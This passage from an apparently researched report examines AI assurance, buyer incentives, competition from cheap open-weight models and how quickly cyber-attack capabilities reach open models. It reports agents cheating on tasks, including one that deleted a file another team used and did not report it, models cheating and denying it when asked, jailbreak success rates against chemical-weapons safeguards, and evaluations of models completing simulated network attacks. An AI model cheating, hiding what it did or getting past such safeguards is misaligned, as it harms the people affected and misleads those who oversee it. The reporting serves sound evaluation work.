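- An organisation must reassess a model after a material change to its training data, its setting or its intended use, and suspend the verification if necessary.
- A developer can show a court its verification if someone sues over an injury or property damage, but only if the verification covered that type of harm. It can't do so if it acted recklessly, misled the organisation or ignored a required correction.
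- Verification gives no protection against the attorney general or state agencies.
- The pilot ends on June 30, 2030.

The third rule gives developers a reason to pay for verification, because it might help them in a lawsuit. That incentive could even cover harm to strangers, if the strangers can identify the model and sue. But developers could shop around for the most lenient organisation, since each one proposes its own standard. The commissioner can withdraw approval from an organisation whose checks prove ineffective, but might learn that they are ineffective only after someone is hurt.

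The pilot is too small and too late to explain much of today's demand for assurance. In *Connecticut Enacts Comprehensive AI Legislation*, Marmor, Serafino and Sisto (2026) expect the hiring rules to affect businesses most, and those rules require disclosure rather than risk assessments.

### Do buyers pay a premium?

There seem to be no public figures for how much more an assured model costs than an equally capable unassured one, or for how many buyers ask for outside evidence. Comparing expensive and cheap models doesn't show how much assurance adds to the price, because expensive models are often more capable too.

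*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) argues that careful companies can't charge a premium because buyers can't tell them from careless ones. It borrows the economist George Akerlof's idea of a "market for lemons". Suppose buyers would pay $100 for a carefully made model and $60 for a careless one. If half of the models are carefully made and all are marketed the same way, buyers will offer about $80. A careful company that spends $90 per sale then loses money, so it either leaves the market or stops being careful, and once buyers notice that only careless models remain, they offer $60.

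The evidence on whether buyers can recognise a careful AI company is indirect. Papakonstantinou and colleagues cite a survey of 56 venture capitalists, of whom 73% agreed that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices are likely to do better financially. Only 27% thought they had the in-house expertise to judge such practices, and 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good. The survey was small and didn't cover hospitals. Still, if professional investors struggle to recognise a careful company, a hospital's purchasing department probably does too.

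A certificate that buyers trusted could solve this problem, which is why the paper recommends one. It wouldn't address harm to strangers, because a hospital that knew exactly how well a model resisted misuse by scammers would still have no reason to pay more for it.

### Competition between firms that use AI

Tsoy's model of an AI provider and the competing firms that buy from it is the most direct treatment of whether competition reduces safety spending. Tsoy sets it up as a game, in which the players move in this order:

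1. The provider decides how much to spend on safety.
2. Each firm bargains with the provider over its fee.
3. Each firm decides how much safety work to add for its own use of the model.
4. The firms decide how much to produce, which sets their prices and profits.

A firm's cost for each unit it sells is

c = a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

Here k is the amount of safety data the firm collects, and n is the amount the provider collects. The exponent ρ is below 1 because the provider's general-purpose data help less with any one firm's task. A larger β means accidents fall faster as data accumulate. The term with b is the cost of accidents that more safety work could prevent, and a is every other cost.

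Competing firms spend more on safety than would maximise their joint profit, because the sales they take from one another cancel out. We can calculate the excess from Tsoy's formulas, assuming that the firms' products are moderately similar (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), β is 1 and the provider does little safety work. Two competing firms would each do about 15% more safety work than the level that maximises joint profit, and five would each do about 53% more.

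Adding competitors can still reduce each firm's safety work. Under the same assumptions, going from two firms to five lowers it by about 17%, because the market is split five ways and each firm sells less, so it gains less from cutting its cost per sale. The level of safety work that would maximise joint profit falls even faster. With enough firms, the effect reverses, because the provider's safety work benefits all of them at once and the provider starts to do most of that work itself.

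The provider has its own reason to limit its safety work. It pays for that work before bargaining and then has to share the benefits with the firms. The firms would be better off jointly paying it to do more, but each one bargains separately. Suppose the firms pay a flat subscription, each bargain splits the gains equally, and ρ is 0.5. The provider then collects only a quarter of the safety data that would maximise joint profit. While the firms are still adding their own data, they make up the difference, so the shortfall wastes money without making anyone less safe. If only the provider is collecting data, the shortfall does reduce safety.

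A provider also does more safety work if it charges a subscription than if it charges by the token, because token fees discourage use and reduce its profit. Most services charge by the token.

#### When firms can switch to an open model

In the basic game, a firm that can't agree on a fee with the provider does without AI. In an appendix, Tsoy lets the firm use an open-weight model instead, which helps it bargain for a lower fee. But the provider's safety spending stays the same, because it depends on how much *more* firms will pay for a slightly safer model, and the open-weight alternative doesn't change that.

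A firm that switches to a cheap, unassured model loses the benefit of its old provider's safety work and has to do its own. It may end up equally safe at greater expense. But if the old provider did more safety work than the firm would do alone, the firm ends up less safe.

In this game, then, cheap competition reduces the provider's profit but not its safety spending, until the profit disappears and the provider leaves the market. That contradicts the intuition that a seller with less money spends less on safety. Tsoy gets this result because the provider never runs short of cash, so it always funds safety work that pays for itself. It also never has to choose between testing a model for another month and releasing it before a rival does. Real AI companies face both problems, so I would treat Tsoy's result as a reason to doubt that cheap rivals necessarily reduce safety, but not as evidence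 that they don't.

Tsoy also considers who should pay when something goes wrong. Moving existing liability from the firms to the provider changes only the fee, because the provider charges the firms more to cover it. Adding new liability increases safety spending if safety work can prevent most accidents. If most are unavoidable, it can reduce safety spending, because everyone earns less from using the model.

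All of this concerns everyday errors, not catastrophes, and firms in the game care about misuse only if it leads to a fine or damages their reputation.

### Do rivals weaken safety promises?

Newcomers may face less scrutiny than established companies. Tsoy mentions a related analysis by Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt (2025), *Safety versus performance*, in which a company can enter the market only if its model is safe enough compared with the others. The analysis assumes that an established company has more reputation to lose from an unsafe model. A newcomer can therefore concentrate on performance and catch up with less data. This would make it easier for cheap models to compete, but the analysis covers market entry and doesn't show that established companies respond by spending less on safety.

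Some companies' rules provide for such a response. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling dangerous capabilities, allowed it to relax its safeguards if another leading developer released a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI would first have to confirm that this had happened, announce the change, judge that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. This clause relies on the marginal risk argument and has the same weakness, which is that small increases in risk can add up. A single open-weight release could trigger the clause if the model were capable enough.

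In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause development unilaterally. This is poor evidence about the effect of cheap models. Even if Anthropic acted out of fear of falling behind, its closest competitors are OpenAI and Google, which also sell expensive closed models.

Cheap rivals may also make expensive sellers more careful. A company can't charge less than a free download, so it has to offer something else, and trust is an obvious candidate. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a trial assessment of the risks from AI agents they use internally, described in the evaluation group METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced on October 15 that it had begun giving six METR staff roughly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk team has, and that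 it can't veto what they publish. Both steps are burdensome, and a careless company would be reluctant to copy them. Neither shows that cheap competition was the motive, since a company might do the same to satisfy regulators or its own staff.

Honesty can also hurt a company commercially. Papakonstantinou and colleagues point out that a company that documents its weaknesses helps its competitors and anyone who wants to sue it, and that it can avoid both by saying little. A developer that never looks for gaps in its safeguards also avoids embarrassing disclosures such as the one in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the report disclosed that Anthropic's filters against bioweapons had been off for eleven months in 133 million exchanges with contractors.

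### How much does an outside review prove?

That same risk report is a good test of what assurance is worth, because METR reviewed parts of it. One part covers misalignment, where a model pursues goals its developer didn't intend. Anthropic raised its own estimate of that risk from "very low" to "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. A buyer who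 saw only the rating wouldn't know that the outside reviewers agreed with it but rejected much of the case for it. The protection from limited capabilities also disappears as models improve.

Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed the report on fairly weak terms. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version, and Anthropic could veto or redact their review. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions.

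Greater access hasn't fully solved the problem. In November METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other AI developers. Competition may therefore reduce assurance for reasons unrelated to spending, because a company with more rivals has more reason to hide the evidence that outsiders need to check a review.

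METR's opinion of this research risk has also changed over the year. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support a rating of "very low". Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the August report that the risk was low, but said Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Public disagreements like these are useful, and few developers invite them. But they concern catastrophes, and a hospital would learn almost nothing from them about how often a model garbles patient notes.

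The contractor episode also shows that a reviewer can test a filter thoroughly and still be wrong about the risk if the company isn't running the filter everywhere. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic hadn't noticed the gap earlier, and it retroactively revised its rating for known chemical and biological weapons.

#### Cheating by closed models

Tests of the models themselves avoid some of these problems, because the tester doesn't need the company's confidential documents. In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. One test measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that it uses 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. In one example, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large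 file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

The results for closed models vary enormously:

| Closed model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
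| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among those that cheated most often, but Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated even more, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). A buyer who chose a closed model for safety could therefore have ended up with one that cheated more than an open model. The developer's name isn't a reliable guide either, since one Google model cheated almost eight times as often as another.

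Even a model with one of the best scores may be dishonest on other tasks. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks earlier in the year. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reported that all five cheated and most wouldn't admit it when asked. The newer models on Gray Swan's list may have improved, or Gray Swan's tasks may be less likely to prompt cheating.

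Gray Swan also found that a single attempt to get past a model's safeguards against helping with chemical weapons succeeded 1.4% of the time with GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% of the time with Gemini 4 Neon. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, someone who tried 50 times would succeed at least once about 51% of the time with Astra and 95% of the time with Neon. Real attempts aren't independent, and the host might ban the account long before the fiftieth. Even so, safeguards that rarely fail on a single attempt may stop a curious teenager but not a criminal who keeps trying.

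Gray Swan publishes scores for good and bad models alike, so being tested by Gray Swan doesn't make a model assured. Someone still has to decide what score is good enough. A hospital might let a model that cheats in 4% of runs summarise meetings but not order drugs. The hospital has no similar reason to set a limit for help with chemical weapons, because most of the people at risk are not its patients.

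## How large is the price gap, and how much use has moved to open-weight models?

Buyers compare prices as well as safety scores, and open-weight models are usually much cheaper. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) gives each model's list prices from July 2026 and the cost of running it through the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a large collection of tests. Services charge less for input (the text a customer sends) than for output (the text the model writes).

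| Model | Weights | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Cost of the full tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | $10.00 | $50.00 | $5,631 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | $5.00 | $25.00 | $3,753 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | $5.00 | $30.00 | $3,443 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | $3.00 | $15.00 | $2,437 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | $1.40 | $4.40 | $712 |
| Grok 4.5 | Closed | $2.00 | $6.00 | $640 |

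Anthropic and OpenAI have released newer models since then, but the table still shows why token prices can be a poor guide to total cost. An output token from Kimi K3 costs half as much as one from GPT-5.6 Sol, yet running the full tests on it cost only 29% less. Kimi K3 generated about 130 million tokens in the tests, roughly twice the median for other models. It was also the slowest model in the table, at less than half of Fable 5's speed. Grok 4.5 was the cheapest model to test, even though GLM-5.2 has lower token prices, so a buyer who wants to keep costs down doesn't have to choose an open model.

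The cost of running a set of tests still leaves out failures. A firm that wants a finished piece of work has to pay for the attempts that fail and for someone to check the results. If it keeps trying until an attempt succeeds, and each attempt has the same independent chance of success, then on average:

cost per finished task = (cost of one attempt + cost of checking it) / chance that an attempt succeeds

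As an invented example, suppose a cheap model costs $1 per attempt and succeeds half the time, while an expensive one costs $5 and succeeds 90% of the time. If checking is free, a finished task costs an average of $2 with the cheap model and about $5.60 with the expensive one. If checking each attempt takes $10 of someone's time, those costs rise to $22 and about $16.70, so the expensive model is the better buy. Checking costs are therefore one reason a company might use a cheap model to sort emails and an expensive one to rewrite its payroll software.

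Estimates of the overall price gap vary a lot, mostly because they compare different models. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) used data from Microsoft's Azure cloud and from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes customers' requests to many models, and found that open models cost about 90% less than closed models of the same measured intelligence. The Stochastic Parrot's *Open models cost a fifth of closed ones* (2026), an automated analysis of OpenRouter's catalogue, put closed prices at a median of 5.6 times open ones, with no measurable change in the gap since 2023. That median counts every model equally, regardless of how much it is used. The gap is much smaller at the top of the market, where Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the best open model three points behind the closed leader on the same index, at 60% of the price.

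Open models are usually cheaper than closed ones, partly because hosts compete. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) explains that any company can run an open model and sell access to it, which pushes the price down towards the cost of computing. But Moonshot priced its Kimi K3 close to the best closed models. If other developers do the same, the open models that could do the most damage will have the smallest discounts.

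### How much use has moved?

Vercel runs a gateway similar to OpenRouter, through which software companies send requests to many developers' models. Its figures for 2026 show a very fast shift:

| Month | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending | Average price of a closed token, as a multiple of an open one |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 11% | under 4% | about 3 or more |
| June | 29% | just under 4% | about 10 |
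| July | 36% | 8.6% | about 6 |
| August | 56% | 14% | about 8 |

The June figures come from Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026), the April and July figures from Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026), and the August figures from Vaughan-Nichols's *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (2026). By mid-October, open-weight models' share of tokens had passed 70%, according to heise online's *Vercel-Index* (2026).

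The last column follows from the other two. If customers had bought 100 tokens in June for $100, open models would have supplied 29 of them for $4, or about 14 cents each, and closed models would have supplied 71 for $96, or about $1.35 each. An open token therefore cost about a tenth as much as a closed one. The gap narrowed in July as buyers took up Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, which cost more than eleven times as much per token as DeepSeek's models. Vercel values all use at list prices, so these figures don't reflect any discounts that large customers negotiate.

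Token shares may overstate how much work has moved to open models. If open models needed twice as many tokens per task as closed ones, a 56% share of tokens would correspond to about 39% of tasks.

Use of open models on OpenRouter has risen. Closed models handled an average of 80% of its monthly tokens in the data that Nagle and Yue studied. Demirer and colleagues, quoted in whoisnnamdi's *Tokens Aren't Fungible*, found that the open share stayed below 30% despite the low prices. By August 2026, Chinese models such as DeepSeek, Qwen and GLM were attracting meaningful business traffic on both OpenRouter and Vercel's gateway, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026). The venture capitalist Tunguz found in OpenRouter's data that use of open models was increasing, but described it as still only a fraction of all AI use.

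Both marketplaces are a small and unusual part of the market. Nagle and Yue estimate that OpenRouter handles just under 1% of paid use. Marketplaces also attract people who want to shop around, and a Vercel customer can switch models by changing one line of code. A bank with a two-year contract, or an office whose staff all have chatbot subscriptions, doesn't appear in the data. If open-weight models had 70% of the use on a marketplace that handled 1% of all use, and 20% of the use everywhere else, their share of the whole market would be 20.5%.

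#### What payments and downloads show

Payment records show that expensive models have kept their share of business spending. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) uses data from US businesses that manage their spending through the company Ramp. Anthropic's Opus and Fable models and OpenAI's Sol and Astra took 69.5% of these businesses' AI spending in October, up from 67.7% in September. The remaining 30.5% includes cheap closed models as well as open ones. Just 1% of the businesses provide 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic get from this group, so the overall share of use could change quickly if those few moved their routine work to cheap models.

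None of these sources covers what people run on their own machines. Companies that host open models also publish their own totals. Lambert (2026) notes in *How big is the open model economy today?* that Fireworks reported handling more than 40 trillion tokens a day for customised models alone. Vercel's gateway, by comparison, handles tens of trillions a month. Lambert calls the available measures of open-model adoption "incredibly imprecise" and warns that the hosts' figures are partly marketing.

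Download counts from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, are even harder to interpret, because a firm might download a model once and run it a billion times, or download it repeatedly and never use it. As Constellation Research argues, building on a model suggests more commitment than downloading it. Hugging Face has counted more than 151,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family.

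Much of the open-weight use on Vercel's gateway doesn't involve downloading a model. Vercel's monthly shares count only the tokens that DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai handle on their own services. They leave out open models hosted by other companies, so the true open share is higher. These four developers could filter requests and ban accounts just as the developer of a closed model could, so a customer who moves from a closed model to DeepSeek's own service may lose the evidence of safety but would still be under the host's control. Vercel's figures don't include the users who pose the danger of unmonitored copies.

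### Do cheap tokens replace expensive ones?

Closed models can lose market share while their use grows. On Vercel's gateway, closed models' share of tokens fell from 71% in June to 64% in July, but total volume grew 59%. Closed use therefore rose by about 43%, while open use roughly doubled. Taboga describes a similar pattern across the industry in the eighteen months after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, when use of open models rose sharply and use of closed models kept growing.

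Use of closed models may have fallen in the autumn, when the open share rose from 36% to over 70%. Total volume on the gateway would have had to more than double for closed use to hold steady. That could have happened, since volume had already doubled between May and July.

Growth in the total can also hide real switching. Google's share of the gateway's tokens fell from 24.0% in June to 10.7% in July, or from 24 tokens to 17 on the same scale. According to Vercel, most of the lost share went to DeepSeek, and the change was concentrated in consumer-facing work such as personal assistants. Google's loss of 7 tokens equals a quarter of the 28 that open models gained. Displacement could be higher than a quarter, because some of the other 21 tokens might have gone to closed models if no cheap alternative had existed.

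Vercel also says demand for Kimi K3 was "new rather than diverted". Its evidence is that use of Moonshot's older Kimi models fell only slightly after the launch. That shows K3 didn't simply replace its predecessors, but users could still have switched to it from Claude or GPT.

Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, found that some earlier releases on OpenRouter mainly attracted new users, while others mainly took demand from rivals. New models gained users quickly, and their use stabilized within weeks. Many apps used several models at once, which makes it easier to add a cheap model without dropping an expensive one. Cheap use therefore doesn't replace premium use at a single rate, and one month's figures aren't enough to determine how the next release will affect demand.

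### How buyers respond to price

Price elasticity measures how strongly buyers respond to a change in price. If the elasticity is 1, a 10% fall in price brings roughly 10% more use, and total spending stays about the same. Demirer and colleagues estimate short-run elasticities just above 1, and call the estimates preliminary. This suggests that cheaper tokens increase use without raising spending much. The response could be larger in the long run, because firms need time to test a model and adapt their software to it.

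Raw market data can greatly overstate how strongly use responds to price. The average price per token on Vercel's gateway fell 13.6% in July while volume rose 59%, but AI use was growing anyway. The average price also fell only because buyers changed models, and would have stayed about the same if they had kept June's mix. *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the average fell another 23.2% in August.

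Not everyone uses falling prices to save money. In July, a quarter of Vercel's larger customers cut their cost per token by more than 30%, while another quarter paid at least 20% more. *LLMs werden radikal billiger*, by asator, quotes a later version of Demirer and colleagues' paper, which found that firms were upgrading to more capable models as prices fell. The median intelligence score, weighted by tokens, rose from 0.30 in January 2025 to 0.44 by the end of the year.

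#### The savings that buyers turned down

In 2025 many buyers paid for closed models even when an open model was cheaper and scored higher in public rankings. Nagle and Yue combined OpenRouter's prices and usage with scores from two sets of rankings to calculate how much these customers would have saved by switching. The savings on OpenRouter that year came to between $104 million and $146 million, or 57% to 80% of the platform's revenue. Their preferred estimate for the whole market, scaled up from OpenRouter, is $24.8 billion, within a range of $20.1 billion to $48.3 billion.

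That extrapolation relies heavily on a marketplace with under 1% of the market, whose customers are probably more alert to price than most. It also treats models with similar benchmark scores as interchangeable, although benchmarks miss much of what buyers care about. Nagle and Yue suggest that customers may have stayed with closed models because of the trouble of switching, trust in a brand, or reluctance to use foreign models, but they can't separate these reasons. Some of the $24.8 billion might be what buyers were willing to pay for assurance, but it might equally be what they lost by not shopping around. The rapid rise of open models in 2026 suggests that at least some of their reluctance was temporary.

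#### Does assurance cause the switching?

The cost of assurance probably explains very little of the price gap. Suppose that testing and safeguards add 5% to the price of a closed model. Without them, a tenfold gap would shrink only to about 9.5 times. At an elasticity of 1.1, the extra 5% would reduce use by 5% to 6%. Even if all of that use moved to unassured models, the loss would be far below the break-even levels of 17% and 75% in the earlier invented examples. The 5% is a guess, and the use that moves might be unusually harmful. But a developer that cut its safety spending would still charge much more than DeepSeek, so it would win back few customers who had left over price.

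A model's restrictions are harder to measure than its price, which is published. The temporary US ban on Fable 5 provides little evidence of whether restrictions move users to open models. Anthropic withdrew the model in June, three days after launch, and restored access on July 1. Daily use on Vercel's gateway then returned almost exactly to its earlier level, but nine in ten of the teams using the model in July hadn't used it before. Most of them would probably have been new even if all the early users had returned, because few teams had had time to try the model before the suspension. Vercel doesn't report whether the early users went to an open model or to Opus 4.8.

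### Which work moves, and which stays

*How should AI be priced?*, a theoretical paper from the Toulouse School of Economics, predicts that users who gain little from AI will adopt a cheap open model, while those who gain a lot will stay with premium models. The seller of a closed model would respond by lowering prices for customers in the middle, who are the most tempted to leave.

Constellation Research expects companies to move routine classification, extraction of facts from documents, and the repetitive steps of longer jobs to cheaper models. Vercel's data broadly fit this. Personal assistants have moved quickly, and DeepSeek handled nearly a third of coding tokens in July, though Anthropic still received more than 80% of coding spending. Customer service may be next. Its share of the spending that Ramp can assign to a department rose from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October, and Kharazian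 thinks this work suits cheaper, faster models.

Work where mistakes have serious consequences has moved to open-weight models more slowly, at least as measured by spending. In June, Anthropic took 72% or more of spending on coding agents, back-office agents and app generation, which Vercel treats as the most consequential uses. But if the rest of the money went to models at a tenth of the price, 72% of spending would buy only about 20% of the tokens, so cheap models could be handling most of the text even in these areas. The division is also becoming less clear, because Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 are the first open models to take on a meaningful amount of work that closed models used to do.

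One job can also use both kinds of model. Constellation Research points out that an agent might call a model 20 or 50 times to complete a business process, so a company has good reason to send the easy calls to a cheap model. A company could buy an assured model to plan the work and still run most of the steps on an unassured one, and an audit of the assured model wouldn't cover the unassured model's mistakes. Heavy users commonly mix models. Vercel's customers with more than 10 million requests a month regularly used an average of 35 models, while those with 100 to 1,000 requests used one. But Demirer and colleagues found that most firms concentrated their use on a single model.

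It's unclear how many high-stakes buyers use cheap models for important work. About one in eight of Vercel's enterprise customers ran an open model in production in June. Databricks, which tracks AI use at thousands of companies, lists Kimi K3, GLM 5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash among the open models on its gateway. But both companies publish anonymous totals, so we can't tell whether a hospital is using DeepSeek to read patients' notes or to write its newsletter.

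Harvey, the legal software company that built a model on Kimi K3, is a clearer example of a cheap model used in work where mistakes matter. Its customers are lawyers, who can get into serious trouble for relying on bad advice, but Harvey chooses the underlying model. A law firm that insists on an assured model would have to ask its supplier which model it uses, and ask again whenever the supplier changes it.

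## How soon do dangerous capabilities reach open-weight models?

In government tests, Kimi K3, the open-weight model that Harvey built on, once completed a simulated attack on a company network without human help, about three months after a closed model first did so. The capability lag is the time between a closed model reaching an ability and an open-weight model matching it. The shorter the lag, the sooner unassured models become harmful enough to lower the break-even displacement.

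### How to measure a lag

Testers give open and closed models the same tasks, find the earliest closed model that scored at least as well as the open one, and count the months between the two release dates. For example, suppose an open model released in June solves 60% of the tasks. If the best closed models solved 45% in November, 60% in February and 85% in April, the lag is four months.

An open model can have a short lag and still score far below the best closed model. The open model in the example trails by 25 percentage points, and its lag would still be four months if the April model had scored 65% or 99%. The lag measures only how long ago closed models scored 60%, so open models might take much longer than four months to reach 85%.

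The measured gap also depends on the choice of test. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue against measuring every model on a single set of benchmarks, because each benchmark is designed for the models of its time. The gap seems to vanish if a test is too easy, because all the recent models score close to 100%, or too hard, because they all score close to zero.

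### The UK's estimate

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked the hacking abilities of leading models since 2023, and it published its first estimate of the lag in July 2026. The tests in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covered two open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. They included 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a code, in four bands of difficulty:

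- 18 tasks for someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security
- 25 tasks for someone with one to three years of security experience
- 19 tasks for someone with three to ten years
- 8 tasks for an expert with more than ten years

Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models of four months earlier, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex. This was true in all four bands, though the top band has so few tasks that each is worth 12.5 percentage points. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. The closest matches were the same when AISI used its full set of 96 tasks and allowed 50 million tokens for each.

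AISI also tested the models on "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines. An attacker who already has a foothold must complete 32 steps to reach their goal. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. On average, it got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, a closed model that was seven months older and wasn't among the best at hacking when it was new.

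AISI concluded that the lag was 4 to 7 months, compared with the 6 to 10 months it had measured for open models released between January and September 2025. AISI considers the simulated network attack weaker evidence than the narrow tasks because it has only a few such simulations. AISI also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or because it can't keep a long plan going.

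The open models were much cheaper than the closed models they matched:

| Open model | Cost per narrow task | Closed model's cost per task | Cost of one network attack | Closed model's cost per attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | $6.12 | $15.17 (Opus 4.6) | $46 | $85 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $0.28 | $12.50 (Opus 4.5) | $1.19 | $85 |

The costs per task cover only tasks that both models solved every time, so failures don't distort them. AISI used the developers' list prices but ran the open models through other companies, so its real costs may have differed. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. The extra attempts help with tasks the model sometimes solves, but not with tasks where it gets stuck at the same step every time.

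AISI thinks it may have slightly underestimated the open models, because it made no special effort to get their best performance. It also warns that its results don't predict whether open models will match the sudden improvement of April 2026, when the closed models Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had seen.

### Kimi K3 and the hardest attacks

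AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 in July, shortly before Moonshot released the weights. Their joint report, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), found that the model was better than GLM-5.2 but far behind the best closed models.

The main test was ExploitBench, which uses 41 real flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. A model receives a known flaw and tries to turn it into a working attack. It gets credit for each stage, from crashing the program to running any code on the target's machine. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports an average score of 76% for the leading US models.

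| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws that the model turned into full control, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Steps completed in "The Last Ones", out of 32 | 11 on average | 17 on average | 28.5 on average |

This is consistent with AISI's estimate of a 4 to 7 month lag. The joint report compares Kimi K3 with models that had made the April jump, while AISI measures the lag by comparing an open model with whichever older closed model it matches. Nobody could yet say how many months Kimi K3 was behind the April models at taking full control, because no open model in the comparison had done it even once.

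The lag looks shorter if a single success is enough. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the simulated attack "The Last Ones" in April. The open-weight Kimi K3 completed it in one of ten attempts in July, while the best closed models succeeded in six or seven out of ten. If Kimi K3's true rate is 10%, an attacker who tries ten times has a 65% chance of at least one success. But one success in ten attempts is consistent with a true rate from under 1% to about 45%. Real attackers also can't always repeat a failed attempt, because it might alert the victim. The simulation has no active defenders or penalties for setting off alarms, and its designers deliberately left a route through the network.

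The joint evaluation was preliminary. AISI and CAISI ran only some of their tests on Kimi K3 because of how Moonshot hosted it, so its overall hacking score comes from ExploitBench alone. They also switched off the external safeguards on the closed US models to measure their maximum capabilities, so an ordinary customer would have got less help from those models than the scores suggest.

### GLM-5.3

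Kimi K3's lead among open models lasted about a month. In August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, according to *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026). That is more than twice the score of its predecessor, GLM-5.2, and closes more than half of the gap between GLM-5.2 and the US models that AISI and CAISI tested in July. Z.ai reported this score itself. However, Japan's AI Safety Institute also found GLM-5.3 more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

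On another benchmark, CyberGym, the lag seems to have disappeared. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5%, compared with 83.8% for Anthropic's Mythos 5 at its launch. CyberGym tests how well models find known flaws, which is easier than turning them into attacks. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) notes that the benchmark's creators got 759 crashes from programs but could confirm only 9 previously unknown flaws after checking by hand. An open model may therefore catch up at finding possible flaws well before it catches up at exploiting them.

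Other testers still find a lag of several months:

- Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, places GLM-5.3 where the best closed models were 6 to 7 months earlier. The estimate uses an index of hacking ability from the research group Epoch AI.
- Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, find that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, is good at building complete attacks without help. Z.ai released it less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and has a commercial reason to emphasise the dangers of its models.
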